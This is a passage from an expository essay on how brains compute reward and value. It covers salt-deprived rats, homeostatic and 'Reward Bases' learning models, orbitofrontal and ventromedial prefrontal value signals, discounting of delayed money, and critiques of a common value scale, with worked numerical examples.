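Philosophers have developed a version of this reply for pleasure. Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience represents how good or bad something is for the animal. He also describes growing support for the idea that this pleasantness is the common currency of intuitive decisions. If he is right, liking is the closest thing to the underlying evaluation, and wanting normally follows from it. This is compatible with the behavior of the rats without dopamine, because their evaluation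 could be intact while the link from evaluation to action has failed, but they do show that pleasantness is not enough to produce a choice.

The reply would explain too much if it allowed the gain to take any value for any outcome. Suppose food is worth 2 to a person and a drug is worth 1. If the gain is the same for both, she will pursue food more strongly, whatever the size of the gain. But if the gain is 1 for food and 5 for the drug, she will pursue food with a strength of 2 and the drug with a strength of 5, even though food is worth more to her. A gain that differs for each outcome is a second set of values, so it doesn't preserve the claim that one rule governs everything she does.

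Neither the approach reflexes nor the behavior of dopamine-depleted rats requires a second set of values. A fixed response to a cue can explain the pigeon's peck, and a low gain can explain why the rats' eating collapses. Addiction is harder to explain because people seem to pursue a drug over things they enjoy more. To show that this reflects a second set of values, researchers would have to find that the preference for the drug persists after plenty of experience with both rewards, even though people still enjoy the other reward more. They would also have to rule out that the drug has simply inflated a prediction, as it does in Redish's model.

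They would also have to hold bodily needs constant, because hunger makes food, but not water, more attractive, and a single set of values can explain that.

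## Salt-deprived rats: rewards that change with bodily need

Hunger makes food more attractive, but a lack of sodium can make an animal seek out a taste that used to disgust it. Wild animals often run short of sodium, but most laboratory rats never have. A researcher can therefore teach a rat about salt, deplete its sodium for the first time, and test whether it still acts on the value it learned.

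### A cue for disgusting salt water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. Whenever one lever slid into the cage, with its own sound, a fine tube delivered salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was 9 per cent sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater, and it made the rats gape in disgust. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by an infusion of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats could not trigger or prevent the infusions.

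After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, which together mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any infusions, so the rats had still only ever found the solution disgusting. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

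The rats were as attracted to the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not just made them more active or fonder of levers in general. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats find levers attractive, but that would not explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

The researchers delivered the salt again only after this test. The rats made about 40 times as many positive facial reactions to it as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many disgusted ones. Some days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day of the test. Both the increase and the decrease in attraction therefore depended on the body's state.

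### Why past rewards cannot explain the approach

If each infusion during training counts as −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the error rule gives the salt lever a stored value of about −0.99 after 50 pairings. The rule changes this value only when the rat experiences the lever again, so the injections leave it unchanged. Under this rule, the rat should therefore retreat from the lever the first time it appears in the test.

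The missing infusions do little to explain the rats' approach either. Each one is better than expected and moves the lever's value towards 0, but after ten presentations the value would still be about −0.35. By then the rats might have avoided the lever less, but they would have had no reason to approach it. They had in fact approached it on the first presentation.

Nor can a simple adjustment for need rescue the stored value. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (2018) describes an early equation of Berridge's that multiplies a cue's learned value by a factor for the state of the body. This works for hunger, since a factor of 3 turns a value of 1 into 3. But it turns −1 into −3, so the salt lever should have become more repulsive. Robinson and Berridge use a later version that adds a term for bodily state. Leaving aside rewards further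 in the future, it is:

cue value = learned reward + log κ

When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned values stay the same. If salt deficiency raises log κ to 3, the value of the salt lever rises from −1 to 2.

The added term reverses the sign, but if it applied to every cue, the sugar lever would have gone from 1 to 4 and the third lever from 0 to 3. Neither became more attractive, so the adjustment must apply specifically to salt. The rat can make it only if it has learned which lever leads to salt, as well as how bad the result was. Robinson and Berridge similarly propose that the salt lever brought back a memory of the salty taste, and that the rat's brain revalued this taste according to its current state.

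*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments in which the cue was a flavour. Rats that had tasted a bitter or sour liquid mixed with salt later sought out that liquid when they lacked sodium, even if it no longer contained salt and they had not yet tasted salt while deprived. The cue might have become attractive, or it might only have shown the rats a possible way to relieve their need. The lever experiment is better evidence that the cue became attractive, because nibbling a metal lever does not relieve a need for sodium.

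Rats do not always revalue salt so quickly. According to Robinson and Berridge, some earlier researchers found that sodium-deficient rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while deficient. Others found that such rats did press a lever more if it had a distinctive association with salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the distinctive cue explains the different results. A rat might therefore briefly find a cue for salt attractive but see no point in working for salt. Because one taste removes this mismatch, the planning system seems to have lacked information, and the mismatch is poor evidence that planning serves a different reward function.

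### Reward as a fall in need

A single reward function can explain the rats' change of behaviour if the state of the body is one of its inputs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose such a function. They assume that the body has a set point, or ideal level, for each thing it regulates, such as glucose, water and temperature. Drive is a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces drive:

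reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

If there is only one need and drive is the square of the deficit, a unit of food is worth:

- 4² − 3² = 7 when the animal is 4 units short
- 1² − 0² = 1 when it is 1 unit short
- 0² − 1² = −1 when it is already at its set point

The same reward rule can make salt bad or good, depending on the state of the rat's body. Suppose an infusion supplies 2 units of sodium. It is worth 0² − 2² = −4 to a rat in balance and 4² − 2² = 12 to a rat that is 4 units short.

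Squaring the deficit also makes the animal cautious. At a deficit of 4, a guaranteed 2 units of food is worth 12. An even chance of 4 units or nothing also averages 2 units but is worth only 8, because each additional unit meets a smaller need.

However, a definition of reward does not explain how a rat could know that salt would now be good. Keramati and Gutkin's basic learner has to experience an outcome in a given bodily state before it learns the outcome's value in that state, so it would have retreated from the lever. They also describe a version that plans by predicting the outcome's sensory properties and calculating how far the outcome would reduce the present need. This version would value the salt at 12 before tasting it. It explains the approach to the lever well, but it would also work for salt straight away, which makes it harder to explain why some rats needed to taste the salt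 first.

### Why seeking reward protects the body

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any course of action that ends at the set point, maximising reward and staying close to the set point amount to the same thing, provided the animal discounts the future. The proof depends on this equation:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The starting drive is fixed, so as long as γ is below 1, the only way to increase the left-hand side is to reduce the drive the animal experiences along the way.

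Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 4 and γ is 0.9. If it goes directly to its set point, its total reward is 4. If it first lets its drive rise to 9 and then recovers, it gets 4 − 9 = −5 and then 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, for a lower total of 3.1. Without discounting, the detour's rewards would be −5 and 9, which also total 4, so the animal would have no reason to avoid a dangerous swing as long as it recovered. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is one reason animals discount rewards.

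Their theory can also explain how animals prepare for a need before it arises. In an experiment they simulate, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always preceded by a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. In the simulation, this response earns more reward than doing nothing because it prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature later. A model that only multiplies a cue's value by the present need does not easily explain this response, because the rat is not yet cold when the cue appears.

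With more than one need, the reward for meeting one can depend on the other. One version of Keramati and Gutkin's formula is:

drive = √(hunger⁴ + thirst⁴)

If an animal is 2 units short of food and not thirsty, a unit of food reduces its drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same food reduces its drive from about 9.8 to 9.1, a reward of only 0.8. Thirst makes the food less rewarding, even though the food does nothing to relieve it. The reward is still a single number, but it can't be calculated by adding a food reward that depends only on hunger to a separate reward for water.

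Food reduces a need only after the animal has digested it, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates the benefit from taste and other sensations in the mouth. This would explain why thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for a drink did not learn to peck another key that sent the same amount of water straight to the stomach. It would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no energy. If so, the reward is a fallible prediction about the body's needs.

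To explain why people overeat rich food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for palatability that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 3, a unit of food that was worth −1 to an animal at its set point is worth 2. Moving the set point up by 1.5 units, without a bonus, gives the same value, since 1.5² − 0.5² = 2. An animal that underestimates how full it is by 1.5 units would also value the food at 2. A researcher who fitted a reward function to the animal's eating could not tell from the fit alone whether it loved the taste, had a higher set point or misjudged its own hunger. The difference matters for working out what is good for the animal, because only the last involves a mistake about its present state.

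### A learned value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer another explanation, which does not require the rat to plan. In their model, the brain learns separately how much food, water, salt and so on to expect. Each type of reward has its own prediction error. For salt, it is:

salt error = salt received + γ × salt expected next − salt expected before

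To choose, the brain multiplies each expectation by a weight for the present need and adds up the results:

total value = (salt weight × expected salt) + (sugar weight × expected sugar) + …

Suppose the rats learned to expect 1 unit of salt after one lever and 1 unit of sugar after another. While they have enough sodium, salt has a weight of −1 and sugar a weight of 1. The deficiency raises the weight on salt to 2. With these weights, which are only for illustration, the model reproduces the pattern in the experiment:

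| Lever | Expected salt | Expected sugar | Total value in sodium balance | Total value when sodium-deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rat learns nothing new between the last two columns. It had learned how much salt to expect without storing how bad the salt was as part of that expectation, so changing the weight on salt is enough to change the total. If the weights never changed, the total would match the value an ordinary learner stores.

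This mechanism is more flexible than a single stored value but simpler than planning. The rat needs only a running estimate of how much salt to expect, without representing that the lever comes first and a salty taste follows. Millidge and colleagues consider this simplicity an advantage because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to hunger and thirst.

The explanation requires the rats to have kept track of salt before they needed more of it. Millidge and colleagues assume that evolution built in an estimate for salt because salt is so important to the body. That is plausible for salt, but a brain can't have a built-in estimate for everything it might need. Repeating the experiment with a nutrient that rats cannot sense directly could test the idea. Reward Bases predicts that the cue's value would not change suddenly in that case.

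A refinement of the model makes the assumption harder to justify. Animals seem to learn less about rewards they do not currently need. In one experiment that Millidge and colleagues discuss, the dopamine neurons of animals trained while full later responded as if the animals had never learned the task. The model can account for this by multiplying each prediction error by the current need, so that learning slows when the need is small. But the salt rats evidently learned a good deal about salt while they had plenty of sodium. Perhaps they learned anyway because the taste was so unpleasant, in which case need is not the only thing that controls the speed of learning.

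Reward Bases and Keramati and Gutkin's theory also value large amounts differently. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, if drive is the square of the deficit, 8 units of food eaten at once are worth 4² − 4² = 0 to an animal that is 4 units short, because they leave it as far above its set point as it was below. In Reward Bases, with the weight for hunger fixed, 8 units are worth eight times as much as 1. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing whether an outcome's value rises and then falls as the outcome gets larger. Reward Bases could reproduce such a fall only by changing how it counts large amounts.

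### Separate signals for separate needs

There is good evidence that the brain receives separate information about different needs. Much of it passes through the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate hunger, thirst and temperature. Keramati and Gutkin describe how one part of the hypothalamus responds to hormones that reflect hunger and the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate. Ghrelin, which rises with hunger, increases the activity of dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin reduce it. Millidge and colleagues cite evidence that stimulating certain neurons in the hypothalamus makes animals drink within seconds, even when they have had all the water they need. This suggests that thirst has its own signal.

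Robinson and Berridge explain that the body also signals sodium deficiency by raising the hormones aldosterone and angiotensin II, which act on different sets of neurons in the brain. In a separate group of 21 rats, they measured Fos, a protein that many neurons make after they have been active. Fos in the nucleus accumbens rose most in sodium-deficient rats that saw the salt lever. Deficiency without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The groups were small, and Fos doesn't show what a neuron signals, but the result fits the idea that the brain combines the cue with the need when the cue appears.

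Dopamine responses also depend on need. In one experiment that Millidge and colleagues model, rats pressed levers for food or sugar solution after eating their fill of one of them. When a lever appeared, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose less if the lever led to the reward they had already filled up on. This difference appeared on the first trial, before the rats could have learned from a new delivery that the reward had lost its appeal. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* explains similar effects of sodium need by adding a drive function to an ordinary reinforcement learner.

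Individual dopamine neurons may also specialise in particular rewards. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that had learned which pictures came before juice and which before banana. The monkey's choices showed how much it liked each of five portions. All 19 neurons responded more to pictures for portions it preferred, but in 7 of them the strength of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. One neuron fired less than usual at the picture for the largest portion of banana, the monkey's second favourite of the five.

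Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of signals for different types of reward, so the data do not support a version of Reward Bases in which each neuron handles only one type. Millidge and colleagues show in simulations that a network can still learn the separate values from mixed signals. They call the test preliminary because the data come from a single monkey. They also cite recordings in which food and water delivered directly to the stomach activated different groups of dopamine neurons, which makes the monkey result more credible.

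It is less clear that animals need these dopamine signals to act on a bodily need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt depends on the animal's sodium balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change salt appetite, although it did affect how much water the animals drank. Shutting down the nucleus accumbens itself reduced some of the motivation for salt. Salt and water may therefore influence behaviour by partly different routes, even if dopamine neurons respond to both.

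None of this requires a separate reward function for each need. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) cites Weber and colleagues (2025) as evidence that several independent reward pathways from inside the body operate upstream of dopamine. These pathways could still combine in the dopamine system or later. Hamidi and Deacon argue against reducing an animal's goals to a single reward, but they accept that having many drives does not rule this out, because a fixed drive function can turn them all into one number. They base their objection on limits that an animal cannot cross without dying.

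### Goals as set points

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) extend the idea of a set point from bodily needs to goals that people adopt, such as financial stability, good health or moral worth. On their view, a person keeps track of where she is and where she wants to be on each dimension. An outcome is rewarding if it brings her closer to her goals overall.

This explains why people often prefer a mixture of goods. Suppose food and water count equally, and someone is 3 units short of each. If her distance from her goals is the sum of the squared deficits, it starts at 9 + 9 = 18. One unit of each reduces the distance to 4 + 4 = 8, a reward of 10. Two units of food reduce it only to 1 + 9 = 10, a reward of 8.

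Juechems and Summerfield also argue that goals make long-term decisions manageable. A school student who wanted to maximise future reward would have to compare an impossible number of lives. If she decides to become a lawyer, she can work backwards from that goal to a place at law school and then to tonight's revision. This is a reasonable description of how people often plan, but it doesn't explain how she chose law.

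Some of their evidence comes from a task in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The payment depended on the number of whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. Another lion would raise this to 3, while another elephant would add nothing. People's choices reflected both the number of animals on offer and which animal they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with how far a choice corrected the imbalance, independently of the total number of animals. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex varied with the size of the imbalance.

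These results show that people and their brains can track two quantities and the balance between them. They are weaker evidence that people have several ultimate goals, because the rules of the game made balance the best way to earn money, and someone who cared only about money would have chosen the same way. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what the study can show.

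They also acknowledge that not all behaviour reduces the distance to a goal. People eat dessert when they are full and stay at parties after doing their social duty. Money is another difficult case, because people who have reached one level of wealth often want more. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who stop work once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days, as evidence that people sometimes have a set point for income.

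A more general worry is how to measure a person's set points. Researchers can measure a rat's sodium deficit before observing its behaviour, so the theory of homeostatic reward makes falsifiable predictions. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far a person is from her ideal level of moral worth. If researchers infer her set point from her choices and then use it to explain those choices, the account comes close to the as-if claim, which some reward function can satisfy whatever she chooses.

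### One learner per need

An agent can benefit from learning about its needs separately even if it then adds them up. Hamidi and Deacon cite simulations by Dulberg and colleagues (2022, 2023) in which agents made up of several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. Millidge and colleagues found a similar advantage for Reward Bases. Their simulated agents searched a room of 36 squares for three kinds of object, only one of which was valuable at a time. Whenever the valuable object changed, an ordinary learner had to relearn its values, while agents using Reward Bases adapted quickly.

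Suppose one place supplies a unit of food, another supplies a unit of water, and an agent has a need of 3 for food and 1 for water. If the agent stores only total reward, it comes to value the food place at 3 and the water place at 1. After a large meal, its need for food falls to 1 and its need for water rises to 3, but its stored values still favor the food place. With a learning rate of 0.5, one more visit to each place would bring both values to 2, and the agent would need further visits to learn that the water place is now better. An agent with separate learners for food and water has stored the amount of each that the places supply. It multiplies those amounts by its new needs and goes to the water place at once.

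The single learner fails here because it stores values for places regardless of its needs. Gershman (2025) explains in *Subjective functions* that one can treat an internal state such as hunger as part of the agent's situation. A single learner could then store different values for the food place when hungry and when thirsty. With enough experience, it would make the same choices as the agent with separate learners.

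But it would have many more values to learn. In a room of 36 squares, with ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst, it would need 36 × 10 × 10 = 3,600 values, while separate learners for food and water would need 36 × 2 = 72, plus the two current weights. An animal that had to visit every square at every level of hunger and thirst might well die before it had learned all the values.

The simulations therefore give a good reason why evolution might have favoured separate learners. But the separate learners in Reward Bases are useful because the agent adds their values together before it acts, so the simulations don't show that the needs can't be summed.

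## Apples, juice and money: whether choices use a common scale

An agent with separate values for food and water can add them only after converting them into the same units. Someone choosing between an apple and a glass of juice seems to face the same problem, since one is not just a larger amount of the other. According to the common-scale hypothesis, the brain converts the value of each into the same neural quantity.

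### A monkey's exchange rate

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) gave monkeys repeated choices between two juices in varying amounts. When the amounts were equal, a monkey chose the juice it preferred, A, but it switched to the other juice, B, when offered enough of it. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices to find the ratio at which the monkey was equally likely to choose either juice. In one case, one unit of A was worth 4.1 units of B.

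They also recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Some cells followed the value of one juice on offer, some followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and some followed only which juice it chose. Suppose a unit of A is worth exactly 4 units of B. Measured in units of B, the three kinds of cell would then follow these quantities:

| Offer | Choice | Value of A on offer | Value of B on offer | Value of the chosen juice |
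|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 A or 6 B | A | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 A or 8 B | B | 4 | 8 | 8 |

A cell that follows chosen value responds equally in the last two rows, when the monkey chooses 2 units of A and when it chooses 8 units of B. The two drinks differ in taste and volume, but have the same value at the exchange rate inferred from the monkey's choices. The equal responses are the main evidence for a common scale in these recordings. The cells that follow the value on offer are less informative, because each responds to only one juice.

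The neurons' responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it. The neurons therefore encoded the value of the juices rather than the value of the eye movements.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews later experiments that added other factors. In monkeys, orbitofrontal neurons responded to the combined effect of a drink's size and the delay or effort involved in getting it. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons' activity tracked the value implied by that trade. Rats seem to be different, because separate groups of their orbitofrontal cells respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives.

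On a common scale, an option's value also needs to stay the same when the alternatives change. Suppose apple juice is worth 4 when the alternative is grape juice but 1 when the alternative is water. A monkey might then prefer apple to grape, grape to water, and water to apple, a circle like the dieter's with her bun, pastry and tart. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that neurons that tracked the value of one juice responded to it the same way whichever juice was the alternative. If choices depend on these neurons, that would help to explain why monkeys' preferences are rarely circular.

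### Food, goods and money in people

The human experiments compare goods that differ much more than two juices do. In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods* (2009), Chib, Rangel and colleagues scanned people as they made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of each of the three.

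In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined 206 imaging studies with 3,857 participants in total. They counted an effect as positive if activity was higher for outcomes people preferred, and as negative if it was lower. The table shows how many studies reported an effect in each region.

| Studies counted | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Striatum |
|---|---|---|
| All studies with positive effects | 112 of 200 | 145 of 200 |
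| All studies with negative effects | 12 of 77 | 22 of 77 |
| Positive effects while deciding | 22 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Positive effects when the outcome arrived | 72 of 140 | 97 of 140 |
| Positive effects of receiving money | 46 of 82 | 57 of 82 |
| Positive effects of receiving juice, music and other direct rewards | 17 of 33 | 19 of 33 |

A region that responds more to larger rewards may be responding to their importance rather than their value. If so, it should also respond more to larger losses, and its activity would form a U shape, high for very good and very bad outcomes. Bartra and colleagues found this pattern in the anterior insula and parts of the striatum. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum rose more consistently with value. One patch in each of these two regions, about 4 cubic centimetres in size, met all five of their tests: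 more positive effects than negative ones, and reliable positive effects during decisions, when rewards were delivered, for money, and for direct rewards.

These results establish a common location more firmly than a common scale. Four cubic centimetres of cortex contain an enormous number of neurons, and Bartra and colleagues counted any reported peak within a centimetre of a point as an effect at that point. Separate groups of neurons for food and money could therefore lie side by side in the same area. The analysis also measured how often studies reported an effect in the same place, not how large the effect was. If the brain uses a common scale, a $5 note and a sandwich that are worth the same to someone should produce equal responses, but this method could not test whether they do.

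McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013), in *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, looked at fine patterns of activity instead. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the same pattern distinguished high value from low value whatever the type of good. Further down, separate areas had patterns specific to food or to consumer goods. The shared pattern is better evidence for a common scale than overlap is, and the category-specific patterns suggest that the brain may value goods by category before it puts them on that scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review that questions the common-currency idea, describes a study in which activity in the rear of this region followed people's exchange rate between money and seeing attractive faces.

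Some of the studies that Bartra and colleagues included measured the response to receiving a reward, which reflects pleasure and attention as well as the reward's value. *Economic value in the Brain*, a later meta-analysis, used only experiments in which people bid for goods against a randomly drawn price and bought at that price if it was no higher than their bid. Someone who values a snack at $2 does best to bid $2, because with a lower bid she could miss a chance to buy it for less than $2, and with a higher one she could pay more than $2. Across 24 studies with 731 participants, activity in the ventral striatum and parts of the right lateral prefrontal cortex rose with people's bids. Pricing goods may therefore involve more of the brain than the two regions that Bartra and colleagues identified.

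It is also unclear how closely the human and monkey results correspond. Most of the monkey recordings come from the central orbitofrontal cortex, while human imaging usually finds value signals nearer the midline. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that the two areas have few direct connections and call the discrepancy puzzling. Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) scanned macaques for *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* and found that activity in the monkeys' ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value, but in the opposite direction to the human signal.

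### Money now or money later

A common scale should also cover rewards that arrive at different times. Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. Economists often describe this with two discount factors. A reward is worth its full amount, u, if it is available now, and after a delay of t days it is worth:

present value = β × δᵗ × u

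The factor β reduces every delayed reward by the same proportion, while δ applies once for each day of delay. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.999, $11 tomorrow is worth 0.8 × 0.999 × 11 = $8.79, so the person takes $10 today. When both rewards are a year away, β reduces both, and the extra dollar outweighs the extra day's wait.

In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues proposed that two neural systems produce these two factors. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller sum and a larger one that would arrive at least two weeks later, with sums ranging from $5 to $40. The smaller sum was sometimes available that day. The ventral striatum, the medial frontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex were more active when one option was immediate. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were active whatever the delays, and they were more active than the first set of areas when people turned down immediate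 money to wait for more. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system responds mainly to immediate rewards, while a patient one evaluates both immediate and delayed rewards.

However, choices that include immediate money also tend to be worth more. Suppose the value of a sum falls with delay according to a common formula for discounting:

present value = amount / (1 + k × days)

Someone with a discount rate, k, of 0.05 would value $20 today at $20 and $25 in two weeks at $14.70. If the experimenter adds two weeks to both delays, those values fall to $11.80 and $10.40. A region that followed value on one scale would be more active in the first case, and so would a region devoted to immediate rewards.

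Kable and Glimcher, in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), used a design that separates the two explanations. Every choice included the same immediate sum, while the size and delay of the other sum varied. They also estimated the discount rates of ten people, both inside and outside the scanner, and used each person's own rate to calculate what the delayed sums were worth to that person. For example, $40 in 30 days is worth $30.80 to someone with a discount rate (k) of 0.01, but $16 to someone with a rate of 0.05.

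The immediate sum never changed, but activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose with the value each person placed on the delayed sum. These regions were part of McClure and colleagues' impatient system, and their activity should have changed little if they responded mainly to immediate money. In a later experiment, the same two researchers also included choices in which both sums were delayed. Activity in these regions followed the value of immediate and delayed money alike, and did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available.

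The evidence now favours one value signal in these regions over a system reserved for immediate rewards. It does not show that a single process calculates the discounting, since, for example, the dopamine neurons that discount at different rates in mice could all feed into one signal. McClure and colleagues' finding about lateral prefrontal activity still needs an explanation. According to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a 2022 review of eating and food choice, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex changes value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people exercise self-control. Lateral regions may therefore help people to wait by raising the value of the later reward on the same scale, rather than by signalling a competing value.

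### Damaged and stimulated frontal cortex

Brain activity can follow value without affecting choice, so researchers have also studied what happens when the relevant regions do not work normally. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked 21 people with frontal lobe damage and 19 healthy people which of two options they preferred, over a series of pairs with no risk involved. People with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe were less consistent in their preferences than the healthy group, while those whose damage spared this area performed normally.

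Nathalie Camille and colleagues found something similar in 2011 when people chose between combinations of foods. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that patients with orbitofrontal damage were more likely than matched controls to prefer combination A to B, B to C, and C to A. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare any values.

The result doesn't require that conclusion, because a person with an intact scale can still make circular choices if her comparisons are noisy. Suppose she values A above B and B above C but makes a mistake on 10 per cent of comparisons. She will choose in a circle 9 per cent of the time. If she makes mistakes on 20 per cent of comparisons, that rises to 16 per cent, and someone who flips a coin for each pair will choose in a circle 25 per cent of the time. The lesion studies are good evidence that people need this part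 of the brain to choose consistently, but they don't show whether the damage removed the values or made the comparisons less reliable.

Stimulation allows a more specific test because orbitofrontal cells spread their limited range of firing rates over whatever range of values is currently available. Suppose that cells for juice A and cells for juice B can each add up to 16 spikes a second. If A's offers are worth up to 16 in a session and B's only up to 8, each extra spike a second represents a value of 1 in the A cells and 0.5 in the B cells. Using stimulation to add one spike a second to both should therefore raise A's apparent value by twice as much as B's and push choices towards A.

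Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested this in monkeys in 2020. The drinks they offered included lemonade, peppermint tea and salted water, according to Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*. A weak current in the orbitofrontal cortex biased choices towards the drink whose offers covered the wider range of values, as the calculation implies. A stronger current made choices more variable. The bias is particularly convincing evidence because there is no obvious reason why a general effect on attention or movement would depend on the range of values.

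The same laboratory later found, in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison of offers without changing the value of either. The neurons therefore seem to take part in both valuing the offers and comparing them.

Other experiments suggest that animals can often choose between foods without this region. In 2017 Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in rats that had practised choosing between different food pellets in varying amounts. The rats' choices hardly changed, although silencing the region made them worse at adjusting when a food was devalued. In 2020 the group reported that the region mattered when rats first chose between an unfamiliar pair of foods, but not once their preference was established. According to Padoa-Schioppa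 and Cai, damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys also reduces the effect of devaluation but leaves basic food preferences intact.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, got a very different result when they silenced a similar region in mice choosing between juices. The exchange rate between the juices changed erratically, and choices became more variable. The studies used different species, foods and tasks, any of which might explain the conflict.

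One reasonable explanation is that a well-practised animal can remember what to choose without valuing the options again. A rat that has picked banana pellets over grain pellets a thousand times may need only a stored tendency to do so. This fits Gardner and colleagues' findings and the effects of devaluation, which makes the stored tendency outdated. It fits the mouse results less well, because those animals had also learned the task. If this explanation is right, laboratory animals might use a common scale to work out a preference and then stop using it.

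### Choosing without a value number

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that the brain normally uses a common scale, even for new choices. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, in units that apply to every kind of good and do not depend on the alternatives. They accept that people can work out such a number when they need to. But someone who is very thirsty can prefer an orange to a car, and someone who has to get across town can prefer the car, without calculating what a car is worth.

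People also have ways of making harder choices that don't involve a total value. A flat-hunter might take the cheaper flat unless the difference in rent is under £50, in which case she takes the larger one. Suppose she sees three:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | £800 | 30 m² |
| B | £840 | 35 m² |
| C | £880 | 40 m² |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair differs by only £40. But A is £80 cheaper than C, so she prefers A to C, which makes her preferences circular. Hayden and Niv point out that simple rules that compare options on one dimension at a time account for many known oddities in people's choices between gambles, including some circular ones. In laboratory studies where people can choose which facts to look at, they also tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, even though looking at one option at a time would make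 it easier to add up a total for each.

Much of the evidence that neurons represent value has other possible explanations. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. If an experiment uses only three options, a cell that responds differently to each for reasons unrelated to value can still seem to follow it. Its three responses can fall in six possible orders, one rising with value and one falling, so about a third of such cells would look like value cells by chance. The juice experiments are less open to this objection because they used many combinations of juice type and amount, and the cells' responses matched when the monkey treated amounts of different juices as equal in value.

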